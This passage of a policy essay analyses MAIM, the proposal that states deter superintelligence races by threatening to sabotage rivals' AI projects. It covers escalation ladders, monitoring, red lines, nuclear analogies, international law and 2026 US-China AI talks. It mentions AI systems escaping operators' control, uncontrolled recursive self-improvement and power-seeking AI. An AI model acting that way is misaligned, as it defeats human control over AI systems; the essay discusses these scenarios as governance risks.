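5. The rival therefore holds back.

The danger sign for Hendrycks and his co-authors is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. A country that started one might leave its rivals far behind within months. It might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would threaten allies and enemies alike.

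States that feared a recursion could respond in steps, so that the rival has a chance to back down after each.

| Step | Example | Would the victim know? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spying | Hacking a laboratory to follow its progress | Perhaps never |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run | Perhaps not, and probably not who did it |
| Overt cyber attack | Stopping a data centre's cooling | Yes |
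| Physical strike | Firing missiles at data centres | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

Several measures are meant to keep this ladder from leading to war. States would explain the steps to each other beforehand, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of an invasion. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would accept inspections, which could show that a data centre only runs ordinary consumer services. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a September reply to critics, argues that a minimal version of the proposal needs no new treaty, though a more stable one would include verification and enforcement.

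### Whether superintelligence would threaten survival

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubted that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal American models if it wanted to. They also thought both countries could probably protect enough nuclear weapons to strike back.

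Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into a huge one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade, which is ten times the usual rate. At that rate, a country six months behind would lag by five years of ordinary progress. Such a gap would matter a great deal on a battlefield, but it might not be enough to disarm a country with missiles hidden in submarines. That would require a much faster recursion or a lead that lasted for years.

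Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the faster a recursion goes, the less likely anyone is to stay in control of it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best humans in every cognitive field.) If no one controls it, the leading country gains no advantage. This weakens the case for racing but does little to reassure a rival, which would be in danger whether or not the leader kept control.

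Deterrence depends more on what leaders believe than on who is right. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr judged that neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive attack less likely for now.

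That may be changing. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a sign that Washington expects AI to have one winner, although the slogan is not a war plan.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and very unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives anyone total superiority. He is probably right about industry and medicine, where discoveries take years to test. Hacking looks different, since the British tests described earlier found a sudden jump in ability between one generation of OpenAI's models and the next. Gradual progress in other fields may not reassure a rival that cares most about its military networks.

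### What a rival's spies would have to notice

Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show what the computers inside are learning. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips, computing power and buildings, when new algorithms and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that took far less money and equipment to develop than its American competitors. Senior American officials said it had surprised them.

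Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage it by mistake, or might miss a new model design that puts China far ahead. Either side might also spread false information to look less advanced than it is.

False alarms would be common even with good analysts. Suppose a government watches 20 foreign projects, one of which is heading for a recursion. Its analysts have a 90 percent chance of recognising the dangerous project and a 10 percent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms will be false. If the government sabotaged every suspected project, it would mostly hit harmless ones. Waiting for more evidence would reduce these mistakes, but the government might then act too late.

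Inspections would help a good deal, because a government could use them to check an alarm before acting on it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a step it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to the dangerous project, but that would look like blackmail.

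The problem isn't entirely circular, because spies can provide a first look. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax". But Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because American laboratories are numerous and poorly guarded, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state that watches its own citizens far more thoroughly. China's open models give outsiders some view of its progress, though not of what its laboratories don't release. If only one side can monitor the other well, the side that can't will either act on guesses or fail to act.

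### Where the red line would be

A red line is a step that a state says it will not tolerate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. A country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that no single one seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the recursion itself, which they define as "fully autonomous" AI research, as distinct from research in which AI merely assists. That distinction has become harder to apply. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues described AI coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering and thought the early stages of an intelligence explosion were arguably visible. If the share of research that AI does without help rises a little every month, a foreign spy would have to decide how little human supervision makes the research fully autonomous.

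Drawing the line at full autonomy also leaves little time to respond. Arnold cites the possibility of a breakthrough within days, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Months would be enough to detect and attack some projects, but hardly enough for spying, inspections, several warnings and negotiations.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work when the threshold for retaliation is vague. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly what would trigger that response, but no attacker has taken down the American grid. This example only partly supports their argument, because foreign hackers have spent years inside American utilities and have repeatedly disrupted water systems, apparently confident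 that they were staying below the threshold. A vague threat may deter a catastrophic attack but not a series of small steps, and progress towards superintelligence would probably consist of small steps.

MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, which are both easier to monitor than a research method. A line there would give more warning, but it would also forbid much harmless AI and leave states threatening war over buildings that already exist. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary and think inspections would make them possible.

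### Sabotage that a project can repair

Hendrycks and Khoja list good reasons to think AI projects are vulnerable. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The main problem with the proposal is that developers could repair the damage. MIRI notes that they watch a model closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and belongs to several organisations, so one piece of malware would be unlikely to reach most of it before someone switched off the power.

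*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI), counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. In the previous section's example, a calculation error that stayed hidden for 20 days delayed a project by 20 days. An attacker would need nine such errors in a row to reach six months, and engineers would search harder after each discovery. Cyber sabotage alone would therefore probably slow a leading project without stopping it. Abecassis saw the same result in tabletop exercises, where the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects but both kept making progress.

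More capable AI has made it easier to break into networks since the debate began, but it may also help defenders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a state-backed project could use so many AI systems to find and fix its own weaknesses that even the best-equipped attackers would fail. Nobody knows yet which side will gain more, but a defender that expects to keep attackers out has less reason to be deterred, even if it is wrong.

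Sabotage also gets harder over time, because better algorithms and chips reduce the number of machines a project needs, and engineers are learning to spread training across several sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI development for a while but not halt it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree, and want MAIM to prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states can build a system they can verify.

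### The size of the prize

The first of the five claims undermines the last, because a government will accept large losses to get superintelligence if it would give its owner power over everyone else. MIRI doubts that delay alone would discourage a state with so much to gain. Researchers at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, made the related point that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

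Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state that raced anyway. The state would have to spend money and time protecting its project. It might also choose less alarming methods than a recursion. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". These effects are all plausible, but the first two would make a race slower or safer without preventing it, and the last would make a larger conflict more likely.

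To make racing clearly unattractive, the attacker would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only makes an attempt more likely to fail. MIRI considers denial more stable. MAIM starts as deterrence by denial, but if winning the AI race is as valuable as MAIM's supporters say, attackers will tend to resort to threats of punishment.

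### Missiles, and the nuclear reply

Wildeford and Delaney see the risk of retaliation as the biggest problem with the proposal. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which a sufficiently damaging cyber attack might bring a nuclear response. China could not rule out such a response if it attacked an American AI project, so its leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

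Both sides of the debate rely on the same kind of threat. Hendrycks and Khoja use it to show that vague warnings can deter cyber attacks. If they are right, such warnings should also deter cyber attacks on American AI, but MAIM depends on China being willing to carry out those attacks. The contradiction would disappear only if Washington regarded an attack on a data centre as much less serious than one on the power grid, and agreeing on that would take the kind of discussion MAIM recommends.

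Missiles would do more lasting damage, but Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Fewer strikes might be enough if the most advanced project depended on a handful of sites, but the attacker would need to know which ones. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost paranoidly for signs of a breakthrough.

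Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how the less escalatory forms of sabotage could become unavailable. If a project became almost impossible to hack, a frightened rival would have only missiles left. It might then attack the wrong data centre because the other side had begun to hide its work. The danger would be greatest if the government it struck had never accepted the logic of MAIM and saw the strike as plain aggression.

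Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, and note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could combine fear of a rival's AI with fear of nuclear war.

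Countries with weaker AI programmes may be the least predictable. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing the rival's models. China can hope to catch up, which gives it a reason to wait that Russia doesn't have.

### A public warning about a secret weapon

MAIM combines deterrence, which requires the target to know about the threat, with covert sabotage, which usually works only while the victim is unaware of it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

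They are right about the general risk. A government can announce that it will disrupt any recursion and keep its methods secret, as police announce speed checks without saying where the cameras are. But drivers believe the police because they have seen people fined, whereas a government that proves it has access to a rival's computers usually loses that access. Gartzke and Lindsay identified this problem in nuclear crises.

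The victim may also not recognise the sabotage as a warning. Engineers who are used to frequent hardware faults would probably blame a few extra interruptions on the chips. The sabotage would delay their work, but their government would not learn that it had crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use escalating interventions to communicate rising discomfort. A covert intervention can do that only if the attacker admits to it, at least in private, which would give the victim a grievance and a reason to search its networks.

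Deterrence also requires a promise that restraint will be rewarded with a lower risk of sabotage. Suppose a state values a successful race at 100 and a slower, less threatening project at 60, and sabotage would make either worthless. If the state expects a 50 percent chance of sabotage when it races and 5 percent when it doesn't, racing has an expected value of 50 and the slower project 57, so the state does better by holding back. If it expected the same risk either way, racing would be the better choice.

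- Racing is worth 100 × 0.50 = 50.
- The slower project is worth 60 × 0.95 = 57, so the state holds back.

Suppose it then finds foreign malware in the slower project and raises its estimate of the risk of sabotage there to 30 percent. The slower project is now worth only 60 × 0.70 = 42, so racing becomes the better choice even though the threat against racing hasn't changed. Such discoveries are likely because saboteurs have to prepare in peacetime.

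Physical threats mostly avoid the problem. Large data centres are easy to find and everyone knows which countries have long-range missiles, so a government loses little by threatening a missile strike. But such a strike is also the most likely method to start a war, and the less risky methods are mostly ones that a government can't show.

Delaney describes a partial exception. China could insert malicious code into an American model, or merely say that it had. The United States might then be unable to trust the model with military work, even if the claim was false, because proving that a large model contains nothing hidden is very hard. But such a bluff is easy to make, so Washington might well ignore it.

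Covert sabotage therefore seems better suited to delaying a project than to deterring one. A government could still delay projects secretly while publicly threatening open attack. But it would have to secretly sabotage only projects that had crossed the line, or its rivals would stop believing that restraint protects them.

### How far the nuclear and Iranian comparisons hold

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM is meant to stop a project before it becomes dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja see a closer parallel in American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

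| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of Iran | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What brings a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards a bomb | Progress towards superintelligence |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker | Delays the programme | Delays the project |
| Whether the target knows beforehand | Yes | Not in the case of Stuxnet | It has to |
| Whether the target can rebuild | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
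| Whether the target has nuclear weapons | Yes | No | The United States, China and Russia do |

The comparison with nuclear deterrence partly holds. Under both systems, rivals remain vulnerable to each other, and each may hold back because trying to win could end in disaster. Hendrycks and Khoja also make a fair point that nuclear deterrence has survived even though reality never quite matched the theory.

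The difference in timing is more serious. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War stable. A government that received an ambiguous warning then could wait, because enough of its missiles would survive a first strike to retaliate. Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its only chance to sabotage a rival's project, since the rival's AI might soon be able to block an attack. An ambiguous warning would therefore be a reason to act early.

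The sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme is the better model for what an attacker would do under MAIM, because it was meant to prevent rather than punish, and Iran could repair the damage. Wildeford and Delaney note that countries outside the five official nuclear powers are forbidden even to build a bomb, which is closer to MAIM than the rules between nuclear powers are. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Its progress was also easier to measure than progress in AI. Inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh enriched uranium, and specialists knew roughly how much material a bomb requires, whereas AI has no comparable quantity.

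The outcome in Iran is not encouraging for MAIM either. Stuxnet gained little time, and Iran's enemies eventually bombed its nuclear sites anyway. Iran did not know about the malware, so Stuxnet could not have deterred it, and the case provides little evidence about deterrence by sabotage. But it suggests that governments that rely on delaying a programme may later feel they have to bomb it.

### Whether a race would be safer

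Supporters of MAIM can accept many of these dangers and still argue that an unrestrained race would be worse. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make states nervous even if no one had proposed MAIM.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that an AI race itself makes war more likely. AI might help one side find the other's submarines and missiles, so each would fear losing its nuclear forces. Swarms of autonomous weapons could attack command systems too quickly for anyone to respond. Military decisions might come to depend on AI systems that leave leaders little time to correct a mistake. A race would worsen these risks because governments would be more hostile to each other and put less effort into safety.

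Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries each decide whether to race to develop AI. If neither races, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. They then lower the score for a mutual race to 1, because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser.

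| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

The numbers only rank the outcomes by preference. Under this ranking, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it does better by racing if its rival races, so fear that the rival will race could start a race that neither wants. A threat of sabotage could help by pushing the value of racing alone below 3, which would give each country a positive reason to hold back as long as the other does. A verified agreement could do the same.

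Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know whether MAIM or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. Deterrence would buy time for safety research, but it might also encourage states to train AI systems to outmanoeuvre their rivals, which could make those systems more likely to seek power. They prefer international cooperation, with deterrence as a possible stopgap.

Delaney estimates the likelihood of the MAIM scenario, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power, 60 percent that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and 60 percent that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The result would be 39 percent if every estimate were ten points higher, and 15 percent if every estimate were ten points lower.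 The estimates are rough, and Delaney notes that they affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that such a standoff is the natural result of an AI race.

### Whether to leave AI projects vulnerable

The dispute directly affects decisions about security. According to Delaney, a supporter of MAIM might build data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cyber security, so that a frightened rival could use hackers instead of missiles. An opponent might instead protect data centres, spread training over many sites and promise severe retaliation.

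Researchers at RAND have proposed a third course. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making those projects hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published in April, sets out a similar plan. The United States would strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

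The RAND approach needs no red line and no agreement about when an attack is justified. It would also protect against criminals and smaller states, which could exploit many of the same weaknesses that MAIM would leave open for China. Its drawback is that a secret, heavily protected superintelligence project would probably frighten China and Russia, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. They would have little reason to trust promises of restraint from a country that might soon be strong enough to break them. Letting inspectors see what the project was doing would make it less frightening, so inspections are worth pursuing under either plan.

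## Law and agreements on attacking hazardous programmes and AI facilities

Governments have agreed on some limits to attacks on dangerous sites, and an agreement about AI facilities could draw on them. Existing law forbids most sabotage of another country's nuclear programme, even when the purpose is to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But states have followed these rules unevenly, and none was written for data centres.

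### When sabotage counts as force

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, but it lets a state defend itself by force if it suffers an armed attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held that not every use of force is an armed attack. In a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, it ruled that arming and training the rebels was a use of force but not an armed attack, and that merely funding them was neither. On this view, a state that suffers a lesser use of force may protest or demand compensation but may not respond with military force. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force.

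Most governments that have published a view on when a cyber operation counts as force compare its effects with those of a conventional attack. In 2012 the US State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, gave three examples of hacking that would count: causing a meltdown at a nuclear plant, opening a dam above a populated area, and crashing aircraft by disabling air traffic control.

Stuxnet probably counts as a use of force under this test. Few lawyers would hesitate to call it force if agents had broken several hundred centrifuges with explosives. The Tallinn Manual, written by a group of legal experts at CCDCOE's invitation and published in 2013, treats Stuxnet as a clear case of force. Only some of those experts thought it was also an armed attack. That claim is weaker because nobody was hurt and the damage stayed inside one plant. Under Washington's own doctrine, though, Iran would have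 had a right to defend itself by force. Iran never publicly claimed that right, and it would have struggled to show that force was still necessary once the malware had stopped working.

Sabotage that does not amount to a use of force can still be illegal. Roscini (2014), in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, treats any attack like Stuxnet as at least a breach of sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. If the attacker also meant to coerce the victim's government, the attack is also an unlawful intervention. Britain, however, has denied since 2018 that a separate rule of sovereignty forbids hacking. Lawyers agree even less about hidden access. The Tallinn experts could not decide whether planting malware that does no physical damage breaks the law, so planting it for later use, known as prepositioning, may be legal.

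| Operation | Effect | Most likely category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volt Typhoon | Hidden access to utilities | Disputed, possibly legal |
| Fast16 | False results on working computers | Breach of sovereignty |
| Stuxnet | Several hundred broken centrifuges | Use of force |
| Hidden error in an AI training run | Weeks of lost work | Breach of sovereignty, perhaps force if the loss is very large |
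| Missile strike on a data centre | Destroyed buildings, probably deaths | Armed attack |

A cyber operation against an AI training run is hard to classify when the loss is purely economic. France said in 2019 that considerable economic damage could make a cyber operation an armed attack, but few other governments have taken that position.

The UN Charter's ban on threats of force creates a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal if carrying out the threat would be. A government that publicly threatened to fire missiles at a rival's data centres would therefore break the Charter, unless the strike itself would be lawful self-defence. The law is much less clear about quietly slowing a training run, but a government can't easily make a threat to do that credible.

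### Whether a good cause makes sabotage legal

International law allows some countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that an injured state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. Roscini asks whether this could excuse cyber sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. Writing on the evidence up to November 2013, he finds three obstacles:

1. Iran must have broken the law first. No general rule bans countries from having nuclear weapons, so the wrong has to be a breach of a particular obligation. Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but nobody had conclusively shown that it was making a bomb. It may have broken its inspection agreement with the IAEA, which is not automatically a breach of the treaty. It had clearly defied Security Council orders to stop enriching uranium.
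2. The saboteur must be an injured state. Under some disarmament treaties, each party's restraint depends on everyone else's, so cheating by one injures all. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is lopsided, because the United States and four other nuclear powers never promised to do without the bomb. If Iran cheats, their own obligations under that rule do not change, because they have none. A breach of the inspection agreement would arguably injure only the IAEA.
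3. The Security Council had already imposed sanctions, which arguably removed other states' right to take countermeasures of their own.

Roscini concludes that neither the use of hacking instead of bombing nor the aim of stopping proliferation justifies special rules. Some lawyers read the treaty differently on which states count as injured. But even a reading that favoured the saboteurs would not justify every operation, because countermeasures may not involve force, and Stuxnet probably did.

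Governments' reactions to past attacks give this view some support. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Far fewer governments objected when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, in a raid that Roscini says began with a cyber attack on Syria's air defences. The other governments' silence is weak evidence that they thought the raid legal, since Israel did not admit it until 2018 and Syria denied that the building was a reactor.

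A state that sabotaged a foreign AI project today would have an even weaker legal justification. No treaty forbids building superintelligence, so the rival would not have broken international law. To claim self-defence, the attacking state would have to show that an armed attack was imminent, and a research project that might one day make such an attack possible would hardly qualify.

### Three existing protections

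Article 56 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which applies only in war, forbids attacks on nuclear power stations, dams and dykes if the attack could release radiation or floodwater and cause severe civilian losses. A power station loses this protection only if its electricity regularly, significantly and directly supports military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The article does not mention enrichment plants, so it would not have protected Natanz.

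More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not. The protocol failed to protect Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022, when Russian forces captured it and shelling set fire to a training building. No radiation escaped, but the plant has since lost its outside power several times, and reactors need power for cooling even when they are shut down.

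The second is a UN norm for peacetime. In July 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, agreed that no state should use hacking to intentionally damage critical infrastructure or stop it serving the public. The General Assembly called on all members to follow the experts' report on December 23, 2015, the day hackers first caused a blackout in Ukraine. The norm is voluntary and covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a state that considers its sabotage lawful can claim an exception. It also does not clearly cover prepositioning, since an intruder who only waits has damaged nothing. Victims can still cite the norm as an agreed standard when they complain.

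The agreement between India and Pakistan is the narrowest and has the best record. In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Osirak. In December 1988 the two governments promised not to take part, directly or indirectly, in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The wording is broad enough to include cyber sabotage, and the agreement covers enrichment plants as well as reactors. Every January 1 since 1992, the two countries have exchanged lists of their sites and coordinates.

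The exchange of lists has continued through several crises, including the four days of fighting in May 2025. Rumours spread during the fighting that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear site, but India denied it, and the IAEA said that no Pakistani facility had leaked radiation. Neither country has confirmed an attack on the other's nuclear sites since the exchanges began. That doesn't prove that the agreement works, because both countries would want to avoid fallout and nuclear retaliation anyway. Nobody inspects the sites to check the lists, and each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving a plant off its first list.

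The agreement takes the opposite approach to MAIM. Two hostile nuclear powers promised not to attack each other's most threatening programme, much as Mazarr proposes for AI.

### What would carry over to data centres

The nuclear rules exist because damaging a reactor can release radioactive material that harms people far away. A wrecked data centre releases nothing comparable, so the case for protecting it rests on the risk of war and the loss of services that civilians need. Some of the methods used in the nuclear rules could still be useful for data centres.

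Lists of buildings would be easy to draw up, since satellites can already find large data centres. Lists of projects would work less well because a company can move a training run to another site, which it cannot do with a reactor, so a list that the parties update once a year would soon be wrong. If the agreement collapsed, an enemy could also use a list of the sites doing the most advanced work to choose targets.

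A notification agreement would require less of governments. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other before testing long-range missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Governments could similarly announce very large training runs, or report that an AI agent had escaped its operators' control and was attacking foreign computers. Reporting an escaped agent would be especially valuable in the first hours of an attack, before investigators could establish who was responsible.

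Inspection would need explicit consent. Some arms control treaties forbid parties to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of checking compliance, which mostly means satellites. Roscini argues that this rule does not permit hacking, because such checks must respect sovereignty, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such rule anyway. Since satellite images can't show what a data centre is training, an AI treaty would have to let inspectors in or require the chips to report how their owners use them.

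Separating civilian from military computing is the hardest part. Article 56 asks states to keep military targets away from nuclear power stations and provides a sign for protected sites, three bright orange circles in a row. A data centre could display a similar sign, but the same building may hold hospital records, a bank's accounts and an army's planning software. In war, an object becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. An attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against that advantage, and outsiders could rarely check this judgement because neither side would publish what the computers were doing.

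Governments can separate some military and intelligence computing from civilian computing. American intelligence agencies, for example, already use data centres that Amazon runs for them apart from its ordinary customers. Training is harder to separate, because a company may train a general model on civilian computers and later sell it to the army. A rule based on where the military runs its software would therefore protect the training projects that a frightened rival most wants to stop. That may be acceptable in a non-attack pledge, but a rival that fears superintelligence would want inspections in return.

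### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi took a first step towards notification when Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists an AI dialogue, due to meet in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

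The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met. ABC News described the Chinese statement as light on details (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The statement does not define an "AI incident", so it is unclear whether either side would use the line to report or discuss suspected sabotage.

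A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular work between officials suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Such contacts could make a refusal less likely, but they are still untested in a crisis.

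Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this to "any military decisions" and, in the same sentence, ruling out autonomous AI only for "major military actions". The first wording would cover an AI agent that picks targets for a small cyber operation, but the second might not.

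Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, mentions no such agreement, only Xi's call for both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

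Even in Bessent's broader version, the understanding concerns who makes a decision, not what they may attack. A general who personally ordered the sabotage of a rival's data centre would be complying with it. None of the published outcomes forbids attacks on AI projects, lists protected sites or provides for inspections.

### Sabotage instead of an agreement

With so little agreed, some strategists see sabotage as a substitute for agreements. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare two scenarios. In one, countries slow each other's AI development by threatening sabotage. In the other, they build the means to halt dangerous development and then use them together. Barnett and Scher see two advantages in sabotage, which are that it would slow AI down and that it needs little cooperation between governments that distrust each other. Sabotage could also start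 at once, whereas a treaty might take years to negotiate.

Barnett and Scher, however, rate mutual sabotage as carrying a high risk of war and a medium risk of losing control of AI, and rate a halt as low on both. They work at MIRI and favour a halt, and their comparison is somewhat tilted towards it because it sets a messy standoff against an agreement that already works. They do concede that a halt would be difficult to put into practice. If one country cheated, the others might face much the same choices as under mutual sabotage.

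Their more practical objection is that the main projects would have to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists out but weak enough for foreign states to watch and sabotage them. The range of security levels that meets both conditions is probably shrinking, since freely available AI models are only months behind the best ones at hacking.

A standoff maintained by threats of sabotage need not be permanent. Barnett and Scher suggest that credible promises of non-aggression or a share in AI's benefits could turn it into a verified agreement. The threat of sabotage might push a reluctant government to negotiate, but it might equally convince that government that inspectors would be gathering intelligence for the next attack.

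### Sabotage to enforce an agreement

The other proposed role for sabotage is to punish or stop a country that breaks an agreement. The history of nuclear weapons offers a loose precedent. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) notes that states built a system of arms control agreements alongside measures to stop proliferators, and that even rival powers cooperated to maintain it.

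An agreement would remove much of the guesswork. In the previous section's example, analysts watching 20 projects raised on average 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. Suppose that inspectors then check every alarm, confirm 90 percent of the correct ones and dismiss 90 percent of the false ones:

- Correct alarms that remain: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- False alarms that remain: 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

About one alarm in five would be false, down from two in three. The accused government would also know which rule it had supposedly broken and how to end the dispute.

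The legal case for countermeasures would also be stronger. If the United States and China both promised not to let AI do AI research unsupervised, each would keep its promise because the other did, so cheating by one would injure the other. Roscini's argument about Iran ran into trouble over this requirement of injury. But countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force, and the injured state normally has to give a warning first. The cheating state could then search its networks and hide copies of its model. The law does make an exception for urgent cases, and Britain denies that it always has to give notice before responding to covert hacking.

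Missile strikes would remain illegal unless an attack was imminent or the Security Council approved them. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, can each veto that approval, so the Council could authorise force against a smaller country but not against either of them.

The strongest practical objection to enforcement by sabotage is that it can destroy the inspections it depends on. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government, which seemed to confirm Iraq's complaints about the inspectors. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Outsiders then knew less about Iran's uranium than they had before the bombing. States that reserve the right to sabotage projects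 that break an agreement also have a reason to keep hidden access to every project, including those that comply.

An agreement could reduce this danger by starting with visible penalties, such as cutting off the supply of chips. Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility of building controls into specialised chips. If all parties consented to a shared way of shutting those chips down, nobody would need secret malware to stop a forbidden training run. But each government would have to trust that its rivals could not use the shutdown mechanism alone, and the mechanism would be an obvious new target for hackers.
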